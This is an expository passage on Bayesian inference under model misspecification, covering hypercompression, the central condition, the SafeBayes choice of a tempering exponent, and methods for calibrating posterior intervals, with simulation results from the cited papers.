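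This also explains why the posterior moves to large regressions. Apart from the effect of the prior, the posterior favours the value of p whose successive forecasts have the lowest total log-loss. The variance of a regression's forecasts can depend on the covariates when it has many undetermined coefficients, but not when it has four well-determined ones. The larger regression therefore has a lower log-loss and a higher posterior probability, even though its extra covariates carry no information about Y.

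If this explanation is right, the failure should disappear when the forecast's variance can't become small at zero. Grünwald and van Ommen tested this in the 2014 version of their paper by fixing σ² in advance. This sets a lower limit on the forecast's variance, because a mixture of regressions that all have noise variance σ² can't have a variance below σ². When they fixed σ² well above 1/40 and averaged over different values of p, the ordinary posterior no longer failed.

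### Benign and bad misspecification

A model is a set of probability distributions, and it is convex if every mixture of its members is also a member. Linear regression with normal noise is not convex, because a mixture of two normal distributions can have two peaks. This is true even though the regression functions form a convex set, since the average of two linear functions is linear.

Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad if some mixture of the model's members is closer to the truth in KL divergence than the best single member, and benign otherwise. Misspecification of a convex model is always benign, because the model already contains all mixtures of its members.

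The misspecification of the earlier model N(w, 1) can be bad or benign, depending on the truth. If the truth is N(0, 4), it is bad, because averaging N(w, 1) over normally distributed values of w with mean 0 and variance 3 gives exactly N(0, 4). If the truth is N(0, 1/4), it is benign, because every N(w, 1) is already too wide and averaging can only increase the variance.

Yet the posterior in that example concentrated on the KL-optimal value w = 0 in both cases. Bad misspecification is therefore necessary for the failure but not sufficient. The posterior must also stay spread over differing members of the model for long enough to matter. It can do so with 50 coefficients and 100 observations, but not with one parameter and a growing sample.

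### Barron's bound, and what it permits

In 1998 Andrew Barron showed that Bayesian forecasts do almost as well in total log-loss as the best member of the model. His paper concentrated on correct models, but the proof does not need the model to be correct, so the result seems at first to rule out what Grünwald and van Ommen found.

The argument is short when the KL-optimal distribution has a positive prior probability π. The marginal likelihood is then at least as large as that distribution's own contribution to it, which is π times its likelihood. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

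total log-loss of the Bayesian forecasts ≤ total log-loss of the KL-optimal distribution + log(1/π)

If π is 1/100, the Bayesian forecasts can fall behind by at most 4.6 in total, however many observations there are and wherever they come from. With continuous parameters, no single distribution has positive prior probability, and the expected value of the last term becomes (k/2) log n plus a constant, where k is the number of parameters in the smallest regression that contains the KL-optimal distribution. In the experiment k is 6 (five coefficients, including the intercept, and one variance), so (k/2) log n is 3 log n, or about 14 after 100 observations.

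Averaged over n observations, the permitted excess shrinks towards zero as n grows. But the bound limits only how much worse the Bayesian forecasts can be than those of the KL-optimal distribution, so the posterior need not concentrate near that distribution. It can instead put its weight on bad distributions whose mixture forecasts better than the KL-optimal one. If the prior puts enough weight near the KL-optimal distribution and the observations are independent draws from one source, this is the only way the posterior can fail to concentrate there.

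Grünwald and van Ommen use the term hypercompression for cases where the Bayesian forecasts have a lower total log-loss on the data than the KL-optimal distribution in the model. Equivalently, the free energy is lower than that distribution's total log-loss. The name comes from data compression, where log-loss measures the length of an encoded message.

One run of the wrong-model experiment showed this directly. The forecasts were ahead of the KL-optimal distribution until about 100 observations. They were much better at the zero points and sometimes slightly worse at the others. Over the same period, predicting with a single regression drawn at random from the posterior gave a terrible log-loss, which confirms that the advantage came from mixing regressions.

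After about 90 observations the lead had passed 30. If the data came from a member of the model, the ratio of the marginal likelihood to that member's likelihood would average at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio would then exceed e³⁰ with probability at most e⁻³⁰, so a correct model would produce such a lead less than once in ten trillion times. An analyst with real data could not run this check, because it requires knowing the KL-optimal distribution.

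Hypercompression is harmless if only log-loss matters. Grünwald and van Ommen stress that someone who wants to compress data or forecast under log-loss should use the ordinary posterior. Hypercompression causes problems when people use the posterior to predict with small squared error, to judge how accurate those predictions are, or to decide which covariates matter. In the experiment, a lower free energy for a large regression was not evidence in favour of its additional covariates.

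### Experiment and proof

The regression results are experimental. With finitely many covariates, the ordinary posterior does recover, as a 2013 theorem by Pierpaolo De Blasi and Stephen Walker implies it must. The required sample size grows with the number of covariates, so Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many the posterior would never recover. They could not simulate that case and have not proved the claim. They did prove that De Blasi and Walker's condition fails when the number of covariates is unlimited, so the theorem no longer guarantees recovery, though recovery may still be possible.

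A model with only two members suggests why the number of alternatives matters. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the model allows only 0.2 and 0.8. The better choice is 0.8, but after 50 tosses the data fail to favour it about 10% of the time. If the true probability were 0.8, this would happen less than 0.01% of the time. Evidence for the best member builds up more slowly when the model is wrong. With two members the delay is short, but with very many bad members it becomes likely that at least one of them fits the data well by chance.

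Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, turned this idea into a proof that the posterior can fail permanently. Their problem is to predict a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are infinitely many classifiers, and each outputs the value of its own binary feature. One good classifier is wrong with probability μ. All the others have a higher error rate, μ′. On easy examples they are all correct, and on hard examples each is correct with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A fraction 2μ′ of the examples must therefore be hard.

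To apply Bayes' rule, Grünwald and Langford turn each classifier into a probability distribution in the usual way, by assuming that it errs with the same probability on every example. This is the same kind of mistake as assuming constant noise in the regression. The prior over classifiers falls off slowly, giving the k-th classifier a probability of roughly 1/k.

With μ = 0.2, μ′ = 0.35 and 100 examples, about 70 of the examples are hard. A given bad classifier guesses all 70 correctly with probability 2⁻⁷⁰, so among the first 2⁷⁰ or so bad classifiers, one has probably made no errors. Its low prior probability lowers its posterior weight by about 70 bits, where each bit is a factor of two. The good classifier makes about 20 errors, which lower its likelihood, and so its posterior weight, by about 72 bits. Leaving aside smaller terms, the bad classifier's posterior weight is about 2 bits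 higher. With 1,000 examples the reductions are about 700 and 722 bits, and the difference grows to about 22 bits.

With more data, the posterior therefore puts more weight on a bad classifier, although which one keeps changing, and describing it takes more and more bits. Encoding the labels with the good classifier takes H(μ) bits per example, where H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ), while a bad classifier that fits the sample by chance takes 2μ′. The posterior therefore favours bad classifiers whenever μ′ is below H(μ)/2. The error rate of the Bayesian prediction can exceed that of the good classifier by as much as 0.16, when the good classifier errs on 20% of examples and the Bayesian prediction on about 36%. Grünwald and Langford prove that for any μ′ between μ and H(μ)/2, the probability of such a failure tends to 1 as the sample grows.

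In Zhang's example of a correct model that misleads the ordinary posterior, the number of alternatives had to grow with the sample. Here the classifiers and the source of the data stay fixed. Grünwald and Langford show that a different rule, which minimizes an upper bound on the error rate, finds the best error rate from the same prior and data. They also show that, over a long sequence, the Bayesian predictions are wrong on at most a fraction H(μ) of examples, though for μ = 0.2 this is a weak guarantee of 72%.

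### Is the example contrived?

Infinitely many independent features are clearly artificial, and the regression is partly artificial too, because half the data sit on a single point, which anyone who plotted them would notice. Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen" and accept that an analyst would probably have picked a better model after looking at the data. In the 2014 version, they changed the wrong-model experiment in many ways to see what the failure depends on.

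| Change to the wrong-model experiment | Result for the ordinary posterior |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the points at zero instead of half | Smaller errors, smaller regressions, faster recovery |
| Points near zero instead of exactly there, with covariates and noise a fifth of their usual size | Same failure on a smaller scale, but worse than with a quarter of the points at zero |
| Repeated points elsewhere on the regression function | No visible change |
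| Uniform or polynomial covariates instead of normal ones | No substantial change |
| True coefficients of 1 instead of 0.1 | Recovery shortly after 50 observations |
| Prior variance of the coefficients 1,000 times larger | Comparable overall, with the worst predictions between about 90 and 130 observations |
| Prior based on published guidelines for regression | Good predictions with half the points at zero, but errors 20 times larger than before with three quarters there |

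The failure requires noise that varies a good deal with the covariates, but not points at exactly zero or any other special location. It is much briefer when the true effects are large. The prior from published guidelines helped only up to a point, and an analyst could not know that point in advance.

The problem also affects non-Bayesian methods. The Akaike information criterion and generalized cross-validation, two common alternatives for choosing the number of covariates, had errors similar to those of the ordinary posterior and recovered less well. Leave-one-out cross-validation often kept choosing too many covariates. The Bayesian information criterion and tenfold cross-validation eventually found the right regression, but they also predicted badly in small samples.

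There is little evidence from real data. Grünwald and van Ommen cite preliminary work from 2016 by Rianne de Heide, who fitted regressions to daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and to air pollution measurements from London. In both data sets the noise seems to vary, and in both the ordinary posterior overfitted and predicted substantially worse than one with a smaller exponent. In an earlier comparison on several real data sets, however, L. Jansen found in 2013 that ordinary Bayes did somewhat better on most of them than a method for choosing the exponent. Grünwald and van Ommen reply that Jansen's method was a hybrid that also did poorly on their simulated data, so its results are weak evidence about better ways of choosing the exponent. De Heide's two data sets show that the failure can happen outside a simulation, but not how common it is.

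## The case that a smaller exponent repairs the failure, and how SafeBayes chooses it

Grünwald and van Ommen propose repairing the regression failure with a smaller exponent. They argue that a small enough exponent makes hypercompression impossible, and they test SafeBayes, a procedure that chooses the exponent from the data.

### A correct model behind the wrong one

Write t(y) for the true density and w* for the parameter of the KL-optimal distribution. For each parameter w, take

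t(y) · [p(y | w) / p(y | w*)]^η

This is the true density, tilted towards the outcomes that w predicts better than w* does. At w = w* the ratio is 1, so the tilted density is the true density. At other values of w it may not integrate to 1. If the total is below 1, we can assign the missing probability to an extra outcome that never occurs, but if the total is above 1, the tilted density is not a probability density. Grünwald and van Ommen's argument concerns exponents small enough that no total exceeds 1. The tilted densities then form a probability model that contains the true density.

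If we apply Bayes' rule to the tilted model, the factors t(y) and p(y | w*)^η cancel when we normalize, because they do not depend on w. This leaves the prior times p(y | w)^η, which gives the power posterior for the original model. The power posterior for the original, wrong model is therefore the ordinary posterior for the tilted model, which is well-specified. We cannot write down the tilted model, because its definition includes the unknown truth, but we do not need it to compute the posterior.

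The tilted model contains the truth, so no mixture of its members can be closer to the truth than its best member. This rules out hypercompression in the tilted model, and Barron's bound then implies that the model's forecasts approach the truth. Zhang's example shows that the ordinary posterior can fail even when the model is correct, so the exponent should be slightly below the largest value that qualifies.

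In the example with the model N(w, 1) and the truth N(0, 4), the tilted density for w integrates to exp(ηw²(2η − ½)). This is at most 1 for every w exactly when η ≤ 1/4, and η = 1/4 is also the value that gave the intervals correct coverage. At that value, the tilted density for w is N(w, 4).

The same calculation works for the regression data if we fix the noise variance at its KL-optimal value of 1/40. Let d be the difference between a regression's prediction and the true function at a given point. For the points at zero, the tilting factor is at most 1. For the noisy points, its average is exp(20ηd²(2η − 1)), which is at most 1 when η is at most 1/2. The critical exponent is therefore 1/2, whether the model has four covariates or infinitely many.

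But when the noise variance is free, no positive exponent strictly qualifies. A regression that passes through the points at zero with a tiny variance gives half the data an enormous density, and the total grows without limit as the variance shrinks. Grünwald and van Ommen say their argument still holds, with some modifications, when the critical value is zero. Their prior also gives tiny variances almost no weight, so the problem may matter little in practice. Still, the simple version of the argument does not cover their main experiment.

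### The central condition

The requirement on the totals is the same as requiring that

average under the truth of [p(Y | w) / p(Y | w*)]^η ≤ 1, for every w

Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, call this the central condition. For losses other than log-loss, exp(−η × excess loss) replaces the powered ratio, where the excess loss is the loss of w minus that of w*. They show that the central condition includes, as special cases, most known conditions for fast learning, in which the expected excess loss shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. For 10,000 observations, that is the difference between 0.0001 and 0.01. For bounded losses, they prove that the central condition is equivalent to the Bernstein condition, which limits how variable the excess loss can be relative to its mean. Singular learning theory has a requirement of similar form,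 called relatively finite variance.

A well-specified model satisfies the central condition at every exponent up to 1. So does a convex model, because its misspecification is always benign.

The condition controls bad members however many there are. In the normal example with η = 1/8, the powered ratio for w = 1 averages 0.969 per observation. Over 100 independent observations, the product averages 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 0.044, and less for values of w further from 0. The prior weights of these members add up to at most 1, so their prior-weighted total also averages at most 0.044. Adding more bad members cannot raise this limit, although it makes it more likely that one fits well by chance. At η = 1/4 the average for each member stays at 1, which is why an exponent strictly below the critical value is safer. At η = 1 the average for w = 1 grows by a factor of about 4.5 with every observation.

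The central condition is sufficient but not necessary for the posterior to concentrate. In the normal example, the condition fails at η = 1, but the ordinary posterior still concentrates on w = 0.

### When the condition holds, and what it costs

De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, look for the condition in generalized linear models, which extend linear regression to outcomes such as counts and yes-or-no answers. They prove that it holds at some positive exponent under three assumptions:

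- The parameters and covariates stay within limits, which may be very wide.
- Extreme outcomes are exponentially rare.
- The model contains the true average outcome for each value of the covariates, though it may be wrong about everything else.

They regard the first assumption as a mathematical convenience and suspect the third is often unnecessary. The second is essential because, under a heavy-tailed truth, a bad member can beat w* by a huge margin too often for the average to stay below 1.

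For one-parameter models such as the Poisson, they also show that the critical exponent near w* is the variance under the KL-optimal distribution divided by the true variance. This ratio is 0.23 for counts like those Holmes and Walker analysed.

Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, turn the condition into a rate of convergence. Let η̄ be an exponent at which it holds. For any smaller η, the posterior's expected squared distance from the KL-optimal distribution is at most η/(η̄ − η) times the expected value of

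average excess loss on the sample + KL(posterior, prior)/(ηn)

The generalized posterior minimizes this same sum. The minimum value is the free energy at exponent η minus η times the log-loss of w*, all divided by ηn. In a regular model with d parameters, this is about (d/2)·log n/(ηn). The multiplier is 1 when η is half of η̄ and grows without limit as η approaches η̄.

Because η is in the denominator, a smaller exponent slows convergence. An exponent of 0.4 slows it by a factor of about 2.5, and an exponent of 0.01 by about 100. An analyst who chose a tiny exponent to be safe would need far more data, so the best choice is only a little below the critical value.

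The distance in this bound is also weak. A member could predict slightly better than w* on almost every observation but suffer such an enormous loss on a very rare one that its average excess loss is 1. No sample of ordinary size would reveal that it is bad. Grünwald and Mehta exclude such cases with the witness condition, which requires a bad member to be detectable from losses of moderate size. The condition holds automatically if the excess loss has an upper limit.

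### The SafeBayes procedure

The critical exponent depends on the unknown truth, so the analyst has to estimate it. Grünwald (2012), in *The Safe Bayesian*, proposed to do so by testing each candidate exponent on sequential prediction:

1. Choose a grid of exponents that starts at 1 and decreases by a constant factor. In the regression experiments it ran from 1 to 1/256 in steps of 2^(1/3), which gives 25 candidates.
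2. Take one candidate η and set its running total to zero.
3. For each observation yᵢ in turn, compute the power posterior with exponent η from the observations before it.
4. Average −log p(yᵢ | w) over that posterior and add the result to the total. This is the expected log-loss of predicting yᵢ with a single parameter drawn at random from the posterior.
5. After doing this for every candidate, choose the exponent with the lowest total, or the largest such exponent if there is a tie.

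The analyst then computes the power posterior on all the data with the chosen exponent.

A Bayesian would normally treat η like any other unknown and choose the value with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the η whose mixture forecasts have the lowest total log-loss. Step 4 of SafeBayes differs from this criterion only in that it takes minus the logarithm of p(yᵢ | w) before averaging over the posterior, rather than after.

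The smaller regression example, with one covariate, shows how much the order matters. The mixture of members with variance 0.005 and slopes centred on 0 had a lower expected log-loss than the KL-optimal member, so it scores better under the Bayesian criterion. A single member drawn at random from that mixture has an expected log-loss of 3.02, because its slope is usually wrong and its variance is far too small for the resulting errors. The mixture therefore scores much worse than the KL-optimal member under the SafeBayes criterion.

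Hypercompression is strongest near η = 1 on the regression data, so the Bayesian criterion tends to choose an exponent near 1, where the posterior fails. Grünwald and van Ommen confirmed this with the 50-covariate ridge regression. There, choosing η by marginal likelihood gave the best results of any method when the model was correct, but terrible results when it was wrong. Putting a prior on η made essentially no difference.

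They also tested an in-model variant, which replaces step 4 with the log-loss of the one member whose parameters equal the posterior means. In the small example, this member has slope 0, variance 0.005 and log-loss 0.77, so this variant rejects the mixture too. If the noise variance is fixed, the variant chooses the exponent with the lowest total squared error.

The randomized version is stricter because it requires most of the posterior weight to lie on good members of the model, whereas the in-model version accepts a posterior whose centre is good even if most of its members are bad. But Grünwald and van Ommen found that the randomized version needs more data before it gives good results. The in-model version also depends on the parameterization, since averaging a variance and averaging its logarithm lead to different members of the model.

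### How well it works

In the polynomial example with 100 observations, SafeBayes chose an exponent of about 0.4, and the resulting curve stayed close to the true function. In the main experiment, both versions of SafeBayes predicted well and soon settled on four covariates. To reach a given squared error, they needed about twice as many observations with the wrong model as with the correct one. That is roughly the best possible, since half the observations are at zero and carry little information. Raising the maximum number of covariates from 50 to 100 hardly affected either version. With the correct model, both did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

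The smaller exponent made the posterior less concentrated but centred it on much better coefficients. In the ridge regression, the posterior means with exponent η are the ridge estimates with penalty 1/η, so a smaller exponent pulls the coefficients harder towards the prior mean of zero. The repair therefore depends on a prior that favours good regressions. With a flat prior on the coefficients, η would cancel out of the posterior means, and tempering would leave the predictions unchanged.

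Some of the experiments favour any method that stays close to the prior. In the polynomial example, the true function is 0 everywhere, which is exactly where the prior is centred. The main experiment is a better test because four of the true coefficients are nonzero, though they are small compared with typical draws from the prior.

De Heide and colleagues extended the experiments to the Bayesian lasso, whose prior favours coefficients near zero more sharply. This prior had protected the ordinary posterior on Grünwald and van Ommen's data, but it did not when the covariates were sine and cosine curves. The ordinary posterior's squared error at first grew as data accumulated, and SafeBayes predicted much better. At an exponent of 0.25, the forecast's variance was almost the same everywhere, as it is for a single member of the model, while at exponent 1 it was small near the data points and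 large elsewhere. This supports the explanation that tempering works by preventing forecasts that no single member of the model could produce.

They also compared exponents of 1 and 0.125 in a logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, and the smaller exponent gave a substantially lower log-loss. But the best coefficients were again all zero, so predicting from the prior alone would have done even better. When the best coefficients are far from a prior mean of zero, de Heide and colleagues find that exponents above 1 work best, but SafeBayes cannot select them because it searches a grid whose largest exponent is 1.

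On real data the gains were modest. SafeBayes had a mean squared error of 6.04 on temperatures at Seattle airport, against 6.16 for the ordinary Bayesian lasso, a reduction of 2%. On London air pollution data the errors were 1,142 and 1,201, a reduction of 5%. De Heide and colleagues nonetheless describe this as clearly better performance.

The procedure is also slow. With 25 candidates and 100 observations, it requires computing 2,500 posteriors, and de Heide and colleagues could not run their logistic regression version on high-dimensional data. The chosen exponent can depend on the order of the observations, even when that order is arbitrary.

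### What has been proved about SafeBayes

Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes finds the KL-optimal distribution if the prior puts enough weight near it. For any δ > 0, the posterior weight on distributions in the model whose KL divergence exceeds the minimum by at least δ goes to zero with probability 1 as the sample grows. The theorem covers models with infinitely many parameters, and in several settings Grünwald could choose priors for which no method converges faster.

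The theorem has two restrictions. The first is that density ratios must be bounded, which means that no distribution in the model can give an observation more than a fixed multiple of the density that another gives it. Linear regression with normal noise violates this, because the ratio between two normal densities with different means has no upper limit. The theorem therefore does not apply to the linear regression experiments that provide the main evidence for SafeBayes.

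The second restriction is that the theorem applies to a time-averaged posterior, the average of the posteriors after one observation, after two, and so on up to n. This gives early posteriors as much weight as the last one, which makes little sense from a Bayesian point of view. In the experiments, time-averaging improved the ordinary posterior considerably but did not make it competitive, and it changed the SafeBayes results little. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that only the method of proof requires the averaging.

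Grünwald and Mehta removed the first restriction for an exponent fixed in advance. In the regression setting, their result holds if the outcome has a finite third moment, meaning that the average of its cubed size is finite. The proof that SafeBayes can find a suitable exponent covers narrower conditions, and their result does not extend it to unbounded density ratios. In 2017 Grünwald and van Ommen listed that extension as a major open problem, together with removing the time-averaging.

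### When no fixed exponent is small enough

A suitable exponent exists for a given problem if the central condition holds at some positive η, but that η can be arbitrarily small. Suppose two classifiers disagree on half of all examples, with only the better one right on 25.5% of all examples and only the worse one right on 24.5%. With the number of errors as the loss, the condition requires η to be at most log(25.5/24.5), or 0.04. If the two percentages are 25.05 and 24.95, the limit falls to 0.004. An exponent that has to work for every source of data must therefore shrink as the sample grows.

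Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, work out how fast. They study a rule that chooses a distribution q over classifiers by minimizing

n · H(average training error of q) + r · KL(q, φ)

subject to a training error of at most 1/2. H is the same function as in Grünwald and Langford's example, and it measures how many bits per label the errors cost. The weight r, which Zhu and colleagues call λ, sets the balance between fit and prior. The solution is a power posterior with exponent 1/r, for a model in which labels are wrong at a constant rate equal to q's own average training error. At r = 1 it is the posterior that results from estimating the noise rate by marginal likelihood.

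They derive the worst error rate that this rule can approach as the sample grows, over all sources of data and all priors under which some distribution not too far from the prior achieves a given error rate. If that achievable rate is 20%, their formula gives:

| Weight r | Exponent 1/r | Worst limiting error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 27% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 22% |
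| 10 | 1/10 | 21% |

These limits are exact, because Zhu and colleagues prove that no problem does worse and construct problems that come arbitrarily close. Their constructions resemble Grünwald and Langford's. Zhu and Srebro (2025) had already used them to obtain the same limits for rules that select a single classifier, in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*.

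Every fixed weight leaves some excess error in the worst case. The excess vanishes if r grows without limit but more slowly than n/log n. Apart from constants and a term that does not depend on r, the bound on the excess is

1/r + r · [KL(q*, φ) + log n]/n

where q* is the distribution that achieves the 20%. The first term is the cost of too little regularization and the second is the cost of too much. If q* is 10 bits from the prior, the two balance at r ≈ 21 for 10,000 observations and r ≈ 183 for a million, and the excess error shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/√n. The exponent 1/log n that singular learning theorists use corresponds to r = log n, which is also within the permitted range, though the bound then shrinks only like 1/log n.

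This is consistent with the case for a fixed exponent. Zhu and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every source of data, and they accept slow convergence to get it. SafeBayes searches for a larger exponent than the worst case would require, because the problem at hand may be easier.

Zhu and colleagues also ask whether a different prior could produce the same result. Using a weight r other than 1 is equivalent to using a prior on the noise rate that depends on the sample size. For r = 2 and 100 observations, this prior makes a noise rate of 1/2 about 10¹⁵ times as plausible as a rate of zero, and with 1,000 observations the factor is about 10¹⁵⁰. Any fixed prior on the noise rate eventually behaves like r = 1 as data accumulate, so it can overfit permanently. The same is true of the full Bayesian posterior, which averages over the noise rate instead of estimating it. It is not yet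 known whether a growing weight repairs that posterior too.

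## The case that no single exponent repairs a wrong model

SafeBayes searches for an exponent that concentrates the posterior on good members of the model. Statisticians also want posterior intervals with the stated coverage and forecasts that match the data. In the normal example with one unknown mean, an exponent of 1/4 gave intervals with the stated coverage. With several parameters, usually no exponent does this, and even with one parameter, different aims require different exponents.

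### One number for many parameters

Two matrices describe what happens in large samples. The curvature J contains the second derivatives of the expected log-loss at the KL-optimal parameter w*, so it measures how quickly the loss rises as w moves away from w* in each direction. The score covariance K measures how much the gradient of the log-loss at w* varies from one observation to the next. In a regular model, the posterior with exponent η is approximately normal with covariance J⁻¹/(ηn). It is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, which varies across samples with covariance

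J⁻¹ K J⁻¹ / n

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because K sits between two copies of J⁻¹. If the model is correct, K equals J, the sandwich reduces to J⁻¹/n, and ordinary posterior intervals have the right coverage. If it is wrong, K and J generally differ. Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, point out that a single exponent can then match the sandwich only if K is proportional to J.

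Suppose each observation is a pair of independent measurements with true variances 4 and 1, but the model gives both measurements variance 1 and leaves only their means unknown. J is then the identity matrix, and K has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. With a flat prior, both means have posterior variance 1/(ηn), while the true variances of the sample means are 4/n and 1/n. An exponent of 1/4 gives the correct posterior variance for the first mean but makes the second's four times too large, while an exponent of 1 is correct for the second but makes the first's four times too small.

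| Exponent | Coverage of 95% interval, noisy measurement | Coverage of 95% interval, precise measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 95% |
| 0.63 | 78% | 98.7% |
| 0.36 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 99.99% |

The exponent 0.63 comes from a rule that Lyddon, Holmes and Walker published in 2019. It sets η to tr(JK⁻¹J)/tr(J), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. At 0.36, the 95% region for both means together has exactly 95% coverage, but neither mean's separate 95% interval does. As with a single mean, more data would not correct this.

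*Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports the same difficulty in simulations with a wrong model of interacting counts. Raising the exponent above its calibrated value generally reduced coverage more for the interaction parameter than for the other parameters.

### Correcting each direction separately

An analyst who knew which measurement was noisy could temper only that part of the likelihood. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) do something similar in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*. In models that combine several data sets, they reduce the influence of a data set whose model they distrust and keep the others at full weight.

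Tamano and Tomo's method does not require knowing where the model is wrong. It corrects the posterior after the analyst has computed it:

1. Draw parameter values from the posterior at any convenient exponent.
2. Estimate J and K from the data.
3. Stretch or shrink the draws around their centre, using the matrix that turns J⁻¹/(ηn) into the sandwich covariance.

In the example with two measurements, draws at η = 1/4 already have the right spread for the noisy measurement, and the correction halves the spread for the precise one. At η = 1, the correction doubles the spread for the noisy measurement and leaves the precise one unchanged. In both cases, the corrected standard deviations are 2/√n for the noisy measurement and 1/√n for the precise one.

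Tamano and Tomo prove that this correction works in general for any exponent in a fixed range above zero. As the sample grows, the distribution of the corrected draws approaches a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance, and the coverage of their intervals approaches the nominal level. The method extends one that Benjamin Shaby proposed in 2014. In a regression example with clustered observations, coverage and interval width stayed stable while the exponent varied over orders of magnitude. Jewson describes related methods that adjust the curvature of the log-likelihood before the update.

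Using these corrections largely means accepting the objection, since the exponent no longer determines the reported uncertainty. They also work only if the posterior has already concentrated around a single best parameter. In Grünwald and van Ommen's failing regressions, stretching the posterior draws would have widened the intervals but left them centred on bad coefficients.

### Different aims call for different exponents

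In the normal example with one unknown mean and 100 observations, no single exponent gives both accurate intervals for the mean and the best forecasts. The intervals require η = 1/4. Forecasts have variance 1 + 1/(ηn), and their expected log-loss is lowest when this is about the true variance, 4, which requires an exponent of about 1/300. The posterior standard deviation of the mean is then 1.7, although the sample mean is typically off by only 0.2. This exponent improves the forecasts by overstating uncertainty about the mean to compensate for noise that the model leaves out.

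SafeBayes would select η = 1 here, because with a flat prior a lower exponent spreads out the posterior draws without improving their centre. At η = 1 the intervals still have 67% coverage.

Holmes and Walker's rule gives a different answer again. They choose η so that one observation is, on average, as informative as it would be under a correct model, where informativeness is the squared gradient of the log-likelihood averaged over the prior. From the formula in Wu and Martin, the exponent for this example works out as

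√((1 + s)/(4 + s))

where s is the prior's mean squared distance from the true mean. This never falls below 1/2, where coverage is 83%, and it approaches 1 as the prior becomes broader.

Generalized posterior calibration, which Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin published in 2019, tunes η directly for coverage. It creates many new data sets by sampling the original observations with replacement, and computes a posterior for each. It then counts how often the 95% region contains the estimate from the original data, lowers η if this happens too rarely, raises it if too often, and repeats.

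### How four methods performed

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes, Holmes and Walker's rule, the rule by Lyddon and colleagues, and Syring and Martin's calibration. In one experiment, a linear regression with four coefficients, the noise depended on the first covariate. In the most severe version, the noise had standard deviation 1 when that covariate was in its top 5%, 0.01 when in its bottom 5%, and 0.1 otherwise. Another experiment used heavy-tailed noise from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. They simulated 1,000 data sets for each regression setting and measured coverage of the joint 95% region for the four coefficients.

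In their medical example, they also fitted a logistic regression to estimate the diagnostic cutoff, the point at which half of patients say the treatment helped. The true response probabilities followed a mixture of two normal curves, so the logistic model was wrong. They used 500 data sets for each of these settings. The table gives coverage, with the average exponent in brackets.

| Setting | Syring–Martin | SafeBayes | Holmes–Walker | Lyddon and colleagues |
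|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven noise, n = 100 | 98% (0.54) | 87% (0.75) | 80% (0.94) | 38% (2.45) |
| Uneven noise, n = 400 | 95% (0.53) | 84% (0.78) | 81% (0.89) | 69% (1.25) |
| Heavy-tailed noise, n = 100 | 97% (0.92) | 97% (0.87) | 96% (0.93) | 81% (1.69) |
| Logistic, n = 100 | 74% (0.96) | 75% (0.89) | 73% (1.00) | 73% (0.97) |
| Logistic, n = 400 | 24% (0.82) | 29% (0.89) | 23% (1.00) | 24% (0.95) |

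The methods differed less when the noise was less uneven. In each regression setting, the posterior mean had about the same squared error under all four methods, so the choice of exponent changed the posterior's width but hardly moved its centre.

Syring and Martin's method did best with uneven noise, but it had an advantage because it targets coverage, which was also the measure of success. Its result for the joint region also doesn't show the errors in the separate intervals. The sandwich formula implies that in this experiment the first coefficient needs an exponent of about 0.27, while the other three need an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.53, in large samples, the 95% interval for the first coefficient has about 84% coverage and the intervals for the others have about 99%.

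The logistic regression failed for another reason. The logistic curve closest to the truth in KL divergence crosses 50% in the wrong place, so the posterior concentrates on the wrong cutoff. Between 100 and 400 observations, the intervals from Syring and Martin's method narrowed by half, but the typical error of the estimate fell only from 0.59 to 0.50. Resampling cannot reveal this error, because it compares each new estimate with one from the same wrong model.

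Wu and Martin then replaced the log-loss with the number of misclassified patients, whose expected value is lowest at the true cutoff. Syring and Martin's method now gave coverage between 93% and 97% in all nine settings, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.50. SafeBayes, with exponents near 1, gave coverage between 59% and 83%. So a single exponent can be enough when there is one parameter and the expected loss is lowest at its true value.

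Wu and Martin noted that nobody had proved that the calibration method achieves its target coverage. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) speeds up the method by reweighting the observations to avoid computing a full posterior for each resampled data set. As an alternative, Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for the exponent that brings the posterior as close as possible to a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance. For one important choice of weights, this exponent is never larger than the one from matching Fisher information, which makes intervals that are too narrow less likely. Because the exponent is still one number, the posterior cannot match the sandwich covariance when K and J are not proportional.

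### Forecasts that barely depend on the exponent

*Predictive performance of power posteriors*, by Yann McLatchie and colleagues, gives a different reason for doubt by proving that predictions hardly depend on the exponent once the posterior has concentrated.

The proof compares every forecast with that of the KL-optimal parameter w*. If almost all the posterior weight lies within a small distance of w*, and nearby parameters make similar predictions, then the forecast averaged over the posterior is close to the forecast from w*. The same is true of the forecast from the maximum likelihood estimate. Changing the exponent within a fixed range above zero changes how tightly the posterior surrounds w*, but the forecasts all approach the same limit. The result also holds for exponents that shrink as the sample size n grows, if they shrink more slowly than (log n)/n.

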